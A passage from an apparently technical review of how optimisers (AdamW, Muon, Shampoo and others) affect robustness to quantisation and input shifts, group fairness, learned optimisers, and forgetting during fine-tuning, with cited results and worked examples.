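| AdamW | 49.23 | 55.17 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
| Scion | 49.80 | 52.14 | 53.74 | not tested |
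| PSGD | 50.09 | 54.01 | 52.11 | not tested |
| Muon | 47.42 | 50.60 | 50.00 | 47.75 |
| SOAP | 49.08 | 50.91 | 46.22 | not tested |

Shampoo came first at all four sizes, though its lead over AdamW at 760 million weights was negligible. It did not lead among the two smallest models, and at 500 million weights it had the best accuracy but the worst loss. Without rounding, the best Muon model at 1.5 billion weights scored 69.19%, ahead of Shampoo's 68.16% and AdamW's 67.93%, but after rounding it was about 15 points behind both.

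Engineers usually blame this kind of damage on outliers. The method in this study divides the range up to the largest value in a row into equal steps. The row (0.70, 0.12, −0.31, 0.04) has steps of 0.1 and rounds to (0.7, 0.1, −0.3, 0). If the first value were 7.0, the steps would be 1.0 and the other three values would round to zero.

Yet Vlassis and colleagues found that accuracy after rounding did not correlate with either of their two measures of outliers: the ratio of the largest activation to the median, and kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. Shampoo's models had the highest ratios and Muon's had low ones, so choosing an optimiser to minimise outliers would have ruled out Shampoo, whose models held up best after rounding.

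The researchers explain this by separating the error that each layer adds from the error that it inherits from earlier layers. Outliers mainly affect the added error, but the inherited error was much larger in nearly every case. Muon's linear layers amplified inherited errors the most, while AdamW's and Shampoo's amplified them the least. This may be because Muon strengthens all the directions in a weight matrix equally, which leaves fewer weak directions where an error could fade, but the researchers didn't test this. The total error at the network's output did correlate strongly with accuracy, but measuring it requires rounding the model first, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction.

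The differences mostly disappear if training includes the rounding, so that the weights can adapt to it. For models with 1.5 billion weights, training this way lowered the score by 0.8 points with Shampoo, 1.1 with AdamW and 2.1 with Muon, and the three final scores were within 0.6 points of one another.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, whose models lost less than Adam's on six of eight benchmarks. That study used GPTQ, a more careful method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. The ranking of optimisers may therefore depend on the rounding method.

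*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion weights that tolerated four-bit rounding much better than a comparison model trained with Adam. Its developers trained it with Muon, but they also changed the normalisation and the embeddings to prevent outliers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the optimiser.

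## Robustness to changed inputs

SAM prepares a model for changes in its weights, but its inputs can change too. Consider a network that learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. After training, it might meet four kinds of change:

- noise, such as random grain from a poor camera
- an attack, in which someone chooses small pixel changes that make the network answer wrongly
- a new domain, such as drawings of birds
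- a different mix of groups, such as many more waterbirds on land, which were rare in training

Robustness to one kind of input change doesn't imply robustness to the others. Random noise and an attack, for example, can change every pixel by the same amount but have very different effects. A linear model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 and add up the results. If every pixel randomly rises or falls by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that none cancel, which moves the total by 1.

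### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change an attacker could make:

minimise over w: the average over examples of max L(w; x + δ, y), over all changes δ with no entry larger than ε

Here x is an input, y is its label and ε limits the attacker. SAM has the same form, except that its inner maximum is over changes to the weights. The inner maximum is too hard to find exactly, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

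1. Start from a random point close to the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and move the input uphill.
3. If any pixel has moved by more than ε, bring it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Update the weights with an ordinary optimiser step, using the altered inputs.

The optimiser can still be SGD, so the robustness comes from the objective. If the inputs are changed in ten steps that each aim to increase the loss, every weight update needs eleven gradients instead of one. A faster version takes only one such step, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that this isn't enough against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks.

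If an attacker can change each input to a linear model by up to ε, the prediction can move by up to ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so adversarial training acts much like an L1 penalty. In the two-weight example, with ε = 0.1, the attacker can move the prediction by 0.12 after gradient descent, 0.133 after sign descent and about 0.10 after the multiplicative rule. An optimiser that favours a small L1 norm therefore gives a little of this robustness without adversarial training.

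Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose that 400 features each average 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds them up is right on about 98% of unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can reverse all the averages, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 2%. A robust model has to ignore these features, even though they are very useful on unaltered inputs. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this pattern in real networks, which after PGD training tend to use only features that correlate strongly with the right label.

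Researchers disagree about how far the protection extends. The 2017 paper found that networks trained against PGD also resisted many other attacks, and argued that PGD is in some sense a universal test of resistance to gradient-based attacks. The 2019 review cites later work in which the protection held mainly for the types of attack used in training.

### Training for the worst group

The inner maximum can also range over groups of examples, as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) points out in a framework that covers both cases. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

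minimise over w: max L_g(w), over all groups g

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this practical for large networks. Their algorithm gives each group an importance q_g, and the importances add up to 1. After each batch, it multiplies a group's importance by exp(step size × loss), rescales the importances to add up to 1 again, and takes a gradient step on the loss weighted by them.

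Suppose 95% of the training images belong to an easy group with a loss of 0.2, and 5% to a hard group with a loss of 2. Both importances start at 0.5, and their step size is 0.5 (much larger than anyone would use in practice). The easy group's importance is multiplied by exp(0.1) ≈ 1.11 and the hard group's by exp(1) ≈ 2.72. After rescaling, they are 0.29 and 0.71. If the losses stay the same for another round, the importances become 0.14 and 0.86.

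Suppose a change to the weights would raise the easy group's loss to 0.3 and lower the hard group's to 1. This raises the ordinary average loss from 0.29 to 0.335, so ordinary training avoids it. With importances of 0.29 and 0.71, the weighted loss falls from about 1.48 to 0.80, so group DRO makes the change. Once the two losses are equal, the importances stop changing.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks on three tasks. The first was the waterbird problem, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The second was recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where blond men are rare. The third was judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI), where training examples containing words like "never" are usually contradictions. They compared group DRO with ordinary training and with fixed reweighting, which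 samples every group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, and its running time was within 5% of SGD's. Fixed reweighting, which is really a change to the data, gave most of the benefit on the two image tasks. It failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasized a rare group that was already easy to fit. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, there is always a fixed set of example weights for which the group DRO solution minimizes the weighted loss. They give a counterexample for non-convex losses,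 so such weights may not exist for neural networks.

Group DRO works only if training stops short of a perfect fit. Once a network has almost zero loss on every training example, there is no worst group left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point on CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Stopping early raised group DRO to 88.3% but lowered ordinary training to 25.0%. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the image tasks.

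Group DRO also needs someone to label every training example with its group. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the method can fail if one group has many mislabelled examples. That group's loss stays high unless the network memorises the errors, so the algorithm keeps focusing on that group.

### New domains

Group DRO trains a model to handle any mixture of the groups in its training data. Doing well on drawings after training on photographs is a different problem, because drawings aren't a mixture of those groups. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for this problem. Most look for something that stays the same across several training domains, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one.

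*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether these algorithms beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark, DomainBed, with seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain. They gave every algorithm the same network and tried 20 random settings for each. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

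Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best of the eight special algorithms averaged 67.2%, and group DRO, with the domains as its groups, averaged 65.5%. Most of group DRO's shortfall came from a single dataset. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more varied image distortions during training, and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared a new algorithm with a weak baseline.

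Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that an algorithm can be useful in principle but impossible to tune. In the Colored MNIST dataset, the relationship between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain, scored 70.2% when the researchers chose its settings using the test domain, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they chose the settings using only the training domains, both scored about 52%. In practice nobody has labelled data from the new domain, because if they did, they would train on it. They therefore argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

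Later work has offered explanations for the result. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, suggest that the special algorithms help or hurt mainly by shifting the balance between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. They recommend ordinary training with regularisation, tuning its strength by holding out one training domain at a time. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) attributes the result to the penalties that these algorithms add to the loss, which can make the model fit its training data worse. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions where ordinary training has already converged.

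Papers on some newer algorithms report improvements under DomainBed's rules. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), for example, reports gains from making the whole spread of losses similar across domains, but its method sometimes did worse than older ones on the Office-Home dataset. The 2020 result no longer shows that special algorithms can't help, but it is still a good reason to distrust any comparison without a well-tuned baseline.

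### Learning the optimiser itself

In all the methods above, a person writes the objective and a standard optimiser trains the model on it. In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) instead tried having a computer search for an update rule that produces robust models, which is the most literal version of designing an algorithm for a property.

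Their optimiser is itself a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. For each weight of the model in training, it receives the gradient, several running averages of past gradients, the weight's current value and the time step, and it outputs the next change to that weight. Two nested loops are involved:

1. In the inner loop, the learned optimiser trains an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images.
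2. In the outer loop, the researchers add noise to separate validation images, measure the classifier's loss on them, and adjust the optimiser's own parameters to lower this loss. They then run the inner loop again.

The inner loop never computes gradients on noisy images, so the classifier can become robust to noise only through how the optimiser changes its weights. The researchers used evolution strategies for the outer loop, which try small random changes to the optimiser and move towards the ones that worked better.

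For one type of noise, a classifier trained on clean images with the learned optimiser had a lower loss on noisy images than one trained on clean images with Adam. At the noise level used in the outer loop, it also did better than a classifier trained on noisy images with Adam. At noise levels more than about 60% higher, the classifier trained on noisy images with Adam was better.

Metz and colleagues then used seven kinds of corruption in the outer loop, including blur and changes in brightness, and tested on two others. The learned optimiser helped with frosted-glass blur, but a learned optimiser aimed at clean images did better on fog. Training directly on corrupted images helped far more, whichever optimiser they used. This is a serious problem for the approach, because anyone who can generate corruptions for the outer loop could add them to the training data instead. The experiment used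 only one small architecture and one dataset, so it doesn't establish that the optimiser learned a general way to make models robust.

### Why learned optimisers are unstable and expensive

Each outer-loop adjustment requires a period of inner training. Metz and colleagues used 256 machines in parallel for a four-layer classifier. Some runs still failed to converge, so they ran three or four random seeds and kept the best run.

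*A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) examines the instability of learned optimisers, which often diverge when they run for more steps than they did during their own training. To see why, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is ½w², so the gradient is w. If the learned rule subtracts p times the gradient, each step multiplies w by 1 − p. If the outer loop leaves p at a slightly wrong value of −0.01, each step multiplies w by 1.01. After 50 steps, w has grown by only 64%, which might have little effect on the outer loop's updates. After 2,000 steps, it has grown by a factor of more than 400 million.

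The same compounding disrupts the outer loop. The loss after t steps contains (1 − p)²ᵗ, so when training is unstable, a tiny change in p can change the outcome enormously, and the estimated direction of improvement becomes very noisy.

Harrison and colleagues' main remedy is to add an ordinary optimiser step to the learned one. If the ordinary step subtracts another 0.05 times the gradient, each combined step multiplies w by 0.96 and the error shrinks. They also kept the learned optimiser's parameters small and divided its output by the recent size of the gradients, much as Adam does. The resulting optimiser stayed stable for nearly 100 times as many steps as it was trained on. Its training used only a small image classifier, but it could also train a transformer with 175 times as many weights. However, with the ordinary step added, the learned step has to be smaller to keep the combined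 step from becoming too large, so some of the stability comes from making the learned optimiser more like a conventional one.

The computation needed to train a learned optimiser has fallen greatly since then. VeLO, a general-purpose learned optimiser from 2022, needed 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) needed 24 GPU hours, and *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) needed 4.5. After training on tiny image tasks, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights about as well as tuned AdamW or better. It also applies the equalising step from Muon, a conventional optimiser, to its updates, and the user still chooses the step size.

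*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reduced compute use to 0.87 GPU hours. Its optimiser performed better than Adam but worse than AdamW on an image transformer, although tuning AdamW took 7.52 GPU hours. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that its optimisers still transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

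This research aims mainly to reach a low loss quickly. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (2023) is closer to Metz and colleagues' goal because it concerns how well the trained models do on new data, but doing well on new data is not the same as being robust to corrupted images. Each attempt would now take a few GPU hours, so someone could repeat the 2019 experiment on many architectures and datasets to find out whether an optimiser can learn to produce robustness that transfers.

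### Do standard optimisers treat groups differently?

Standard optimisers may already differ in how they treat rare groups, and choosing among them would be much easier than learning a new one. *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, compares SGD with RMSProp, which scales gradients as Adam does but doesn't average them. In a simplified mathematical model, RMSProp was more likely than SGD to end at a fairer minimum, especially when one group was much rarer than the other. In experiments on three image datasets, RMSProp and Adam consistently gave fairer results than SGD, with similar accuracy.

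Fairness here means similar treatment across groups. One of the study's measures, equal opportunity, compares the share of actual positives that the model recognises in each group. This differs from worst-group accuracy, because a model that recognises only half of the actual positives in every group satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why scaling the gradients might help. At the start of training, the majority's gradient is so much larger that every step helps the majority, regardless of the minority's gradient. The paper derives upper bounds on how long this phase lasts. If the minority's influence on the loss becomes ten times weaker, the bound grows a hundredfold for gradient descent but only tenfold for sign descent and for the idealised version of Muon. Because these are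 upper bounds, they don't prove that sign descent is always faster. The end of this phase also doesn't mean that the model has learned the minority.

Their experiments suggest that the benefit is often faster learning. When they made cars rare in CIFAR-10, average accuracy on cars over the first 30 iterations was 86.0% with SGD, 91.8% with AdamW and 96.5% with Muon. But after 40 iterations, accuracy reached 99% for both cars and the other classes. The difference was larger for a small language model, where the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens kept rising with SGD but eventually fell with AdamW and Muon.

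An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), is less encouraging. AdamW often reached a given overall accuracy sooner than SGD, but the rare class still needed about as much extra training to catch up as it did with SGD.

There is also direct counter-evidence on fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that SGD tended to give higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups than Adam on CelebA, one of the datasets in the NeurIPS study, but that Adam did better on another dataset, Fitz17k. According to the paper, many studies use one optimiser for everything, sometimes without tuning its learning rate, so a difference that looks like an effect of the optimiser may come from poor tuning.

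Chance is another possible explanation. Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues found that retraining the same model with a different random seed can greatly change its measured bias, and they attribute much of this to the order of the training data, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A fair comparison of two optimisers therefore needs many runs of each. If the groups are known in advance, group DRO is a safer choice than a different optimiser, since it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 41 points.

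## Forgetting less when learning something new

Training a network on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks depend on. If the new data contain no examples of the earlier tasks, the loss doesn't penalize this damage, and the network can lose much of what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. This is a practical problem for language models because developers often fine-tune them on narrow data, such as mathematics problems, and want them to keep their general abilities.

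### How Shampoo accounts for interactions between weights

A gradient describes what would happen if each weight changed alone, but training changes all the weights at once. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂, the target is 2, and both weights start at zero. Raising w₁ by 2 would fix the error, and so would raising w₂ by 2. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 does both, so the prediction jumps to 4, and the next step takes it back to 0. An ideal preconditioner has off-diagonal entries, which account for how raising one weight also shrinks the other's gradient, so it raises each weight by 1 and reaches the target in one step.

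For a real network, such a preconditioner would be enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a matrix with an entry for every pair of them has a trillion entries. Shampoo approximates it with two smaller matrices. Let G be the layer's gradient, with one row per output and one column per input. Shampoo adds up GGᵀ over the steps so far to get a matrix L, which records how the gradients for different outputs vary together. It adds up GᵀG to get R, which does the same for the inputs. The update is

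W_new = W − η · L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4)

L and R together have only two million entries. If they contained only the current gradient, this step would be the same as Muon's.

Pascanu and colleagues call the overshooting and later correction "wasted movement". They argue that it disturbs the network's representations (the patterns of activation that stand for its inputs) and spreads them over more dimensions than the task needs. An optimiser that avoids this movement should produce more compact representations, which leave more room for later tasks and so reduce interference. Its more precise steps should also be less likely to overwrite earlier learning.

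Wasted movement doesn't always have a lasting effect. In the example above, gradient descent with a step size of 0.8 still overshoots, but the swings shrink and it ends at (1, 1), the same point the ideal preconditioner reaches. The argument therefore depends on nonlinear networks behaving differently, which has to be tested.

### Tests on small networks

In one experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on three versions of MNIST, one after another. Each version shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way, so the network has to learn to read the digits again. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo over ten random seeds, starting all three optimisers from the same weights for each seed. They tuned each optimiser separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task.

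After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three tasks. In a network with 100 hidden units, the representation learned with Shampoo also had the lowest effective rank, meaning that it varied in the fewest directions, as expected from the argument.

In the other experiment, networks trained on two digits at a time, making one pass through the 0s and 1s, then one through the 2s and 3s, and so on. By the end, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help. The network trained with Shampoo also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Its representations of different digits pointed in less similar directions than those of the network trained with Adam, so they overlapped less.

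The two measurements may not reflect the same thing. A representation can have a low effective rank because it is efficient or because it fails to separate the classes, so compactness alone doesn't guarantee less interference. The experiments also didn't change the rank while holding the optimiser fixed, which would test whether compactness causes the better retention. Pascanu and colleagues offer both experiments, which use tiny networks, as illustrations.

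### Fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining

Language models have usually been pretrained with a particular optimiser before anyone fine-tunes them. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether that earlier choice matters. They pretrained two models of about 123 million weights, similar to GPT-2 Small, on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and one with Muon. They then fine-tuned both models with each optimiser on mathematics, instruction following and code.

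They measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on web text. Since a higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, they tried several rates, saved models at several points in training, and compared the best trade-offs each optimiser could reach. On all three tasks, the optimiser used in pretraining gave the best trade-off. Models trained with SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

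The result also held for AdamW on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics. AdamW had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than Muon, SGD and LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. People often recommend LoRA because it forgets less. Liu and colleagues reproduced that finding when they chose the learning rate that gave each method its best mathematics score. Once they allowed lower rates, ordinary fine-tuning could learn as much as LoRA while forgetting less.

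Their explanation starts from how much a weight change ΔW alters a layer's output on the old data. They approximate forgetting in a layer as

½ × the average of ‖ΔWx‖²

where x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining data. They found that these inputs are sparser in models trained with AdamW than in models trained with Muon. To see why this matters, consider a neuron with four inputs and an Adam-like step that changes each weight by 0.1. The sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0) changes the neuron's output by 0.1. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the same length but can change it by 0.2. A step of equal length that puts all its change on the first weight would move the output by 0.2 on the sparse input. Adam's habit of spreading its changes evenly is therefore less harmful in a model whose activations are sparse, which is the kind of model that Adam produces.

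Liu and colleagues prove a version of this, but only up to constant factors, and they have to assume that each optimiser shapes activations in this way.

### A better optimiser or a matching one?

How much Muon forgets seems to depend on which optimiser pretrained the model, so Muon is probably not simply worse at preserving knowledge. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found the same symmetry as Liu and colleagues, though their test measured learning. Each model learned more when fine-tuned with the optimiser that had pretrained it. They pretrained two models of 561 million weights, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia text with both optimisers. Perplexity on the Muon-pretrained model fell to 71.6% of its starting value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. On the Adam-pretrained model, it fell to 71.0% with Adam and 71.9%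 with Muon.

They measured forgetting on Llama 2-7B, which its developers pretrained with Adam. Before fine-tuning on mathematics, the model averaged 63.5% on five tests of commonsense reasoning. Afterwards it averaged 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. Muon also scored lower on mathematics, at 57.4% compared with Adam's 61.7%, so its extra forgetting wasn't a result of learning more. With LoRA, the two optimisers scored about the same on mathematics, and the gap in forgetting shrank to 0.8 points.

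The gap can be larger in small models. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compared optimisers at the same fine-tuning loss, starting from models pretrained with AdamW. Methods based on Muon caused roughly 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on a model the size of GPT-2 Small and 2.1 times as much on Pythia-70M. The paper attributes part of this to the mismatch, but the size of that part is unknown because the comparison included no models pretrained with Muon.

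A fair comparison of the optimisers themselves would use each one for both pretraining and fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues did this, Muon had a clearly better trade-off on instruction following and a slightly better one on code. Its trade-off on mathematics was slightly worse, even though the model pretrained with Muon had a lower loss on all three tasks before fine-tuning.

They suspect that Muon memorises examples before it has learned the patterns in them, which would hurt most on small datasets. To test this, they trained models on text after shuffling the words in about half the passages, so that a model could only memorise those passages. Given 128 tokens of a shuffled passage, the Muon model exactly reproduced the next eight 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for AdamW. On normal passages, the rates were 44.8% for Muon and 49.8% for AdamW.

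So the evidence favours fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining, rather than favouring any one optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that choosing the optimiser is especially useful for fine-tuning, when the architecture is already fixed, but the pretraining optimiser seems to restrict that choice too. They trained their own networks with one optimiser from start to finish, so the advantage they found for Shampoo might not carry over to a model that someone else pretrained with AdamW.

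### Learning from the model's own answers

The source of the answers used in training may matter more than the optimiser. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, using mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They also tested a robot-control model learning to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. With RL, accuracy on the new task rose while performance on earlier tasks hardly changed.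 Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities, most severely in mathematics.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger models. The table gives the gain in accuracy on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

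| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | RL: gain | RL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
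| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

According to *RL's Razor*, RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it changes the model's answers no more than it has to. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in wording A 30% of the time, and correctly in wording B 10% of the time. RL rewards both wordings equally. Idealised RL removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving 75% A and 25% B. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use wording B moves the model to 100% B.

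Both models are now always right, but the supervised fine-tuned model has moved further from the original. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's answers. It is 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning. No model that is always right can score below 0.92, because the original gave the right answers a total probability of only 40%, and ln(1/0.4) is 0.92. The additional 1.39 after supervised fine-tuning comes from abandoning wording A for no benefit.

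Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a basic form of RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to whichever perfect solution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Neural networks don't generally meet one of these conditions, which concerns the shape of the set of models that training can choose from.

### Does the size of the shift explain forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their explanation on a small network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits, averaged over the original model's answers, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods and settings. The version of KL in the proof explained 93%, while measures of how far the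 weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

They then worked out which correct labels would need the smallest shift and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with RL. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give, and someone who knew which answers to train on could get it without RL.

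Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL also learns from wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to be why it forgets less. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers forgot as little as the full version, while a method that learned from wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues likewise found that removing an explicit penalty on KL made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented it.

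Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a clearer exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. In their experiment with Qwen 2.5 3B, the RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised model, despite a larger KL divergence from the original. The RL model also kept about 68% of the attention heads in the original model's circuit for science questions, while the supervised model kept 52%. The researchers suggest that preserving circuits may matter more than preserving outputs.

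The claim in *RL's Razor* concerns KL on the new task, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, so their result doesn't test the claim directly. They also started RL from the supervised model, so RL may have repaired earlier damage, and they studied only one model.

### How much is the learning rate?

A more serious challenge is that the supervised models may have forgotten so much because of poor training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1 point and reduced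 forgetting on the old ones by 9 points.

Joshi and colleagues mainly compared their method with self-distillation, which *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced as a way to learn from a model's own answers without a reward. The model answers a question, and a slowly updated copy of the model that can also see an expert's answer acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's probability for each next token towards the teacher's. For both methods, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on nine kinds of earlier ability.

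| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equal on science and tool use, but self-distillation was better on the bar exam, where the model learned more and forgot about half as much. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates. In another experiment on self-generated answers, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the benefit for retention was small. Average accuracy on other tasks was 42.4% after training on the model's own answers and 41.4% after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's, though the model learned the new coding task much better from its own answers.

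Careful tuning therefore removes much of the advantage reported in 2025, but perhaps not all of it. *RL's Razor* had already compared supervised models across five learning rates and four batch sizes, and Joshi and colleagues tested RL less thoroughly than self-distillation. Their result is also consistent with the KL explanation, since small steps should keep a model's answers close to the original's. It mainly undermines the claim that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting.

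It also isn't clear how much knowledge these models lose. Most of the drop that Joshi and colleagues measured was on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem, while scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable. Some of the forgetting may therefore be a loss of the ability to produce a suitable answer rather than a loss of knowledge.

### Replaying old data

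The most direct way to reduce forgetting is to mix examples of earlier tasks into the new training data, which researchers call replay. The loss then rises whenever an update damages an earlier ability, whichever optimiser is used.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) compares replay with RL in a model that mixes two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. The model could represent both, but supervised training on new data alone reduces the old curve's weight to zero, because any probability left on old behaviour makes the new data less likely. With replay, if 10% of the training data are old, the best fit gives the old curve a weight of 10%. An idealised form of RL also keeps the old curve, but its objective includes the old behaviour as part of the target, so it has information about the old task that supervised training on new data alone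 lacks.

Replay takes extra computation and protects only the abilities that the chosen examples cover. It also needs old data, which the developers of many open models have not released. Where old data are available, though, a special optimiser should have to beat replay. In the digit-pair experiment, for example, one could keep a few images from each earlier pair and train on them with Adam. Pascanu and colleagues didn't include that comparison, and the language-model experiments of Liu, Chen, Joshi and their colleagues compare optimisers, objectives and settings but don't include replay.

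## Confining knowledge to chosen weights

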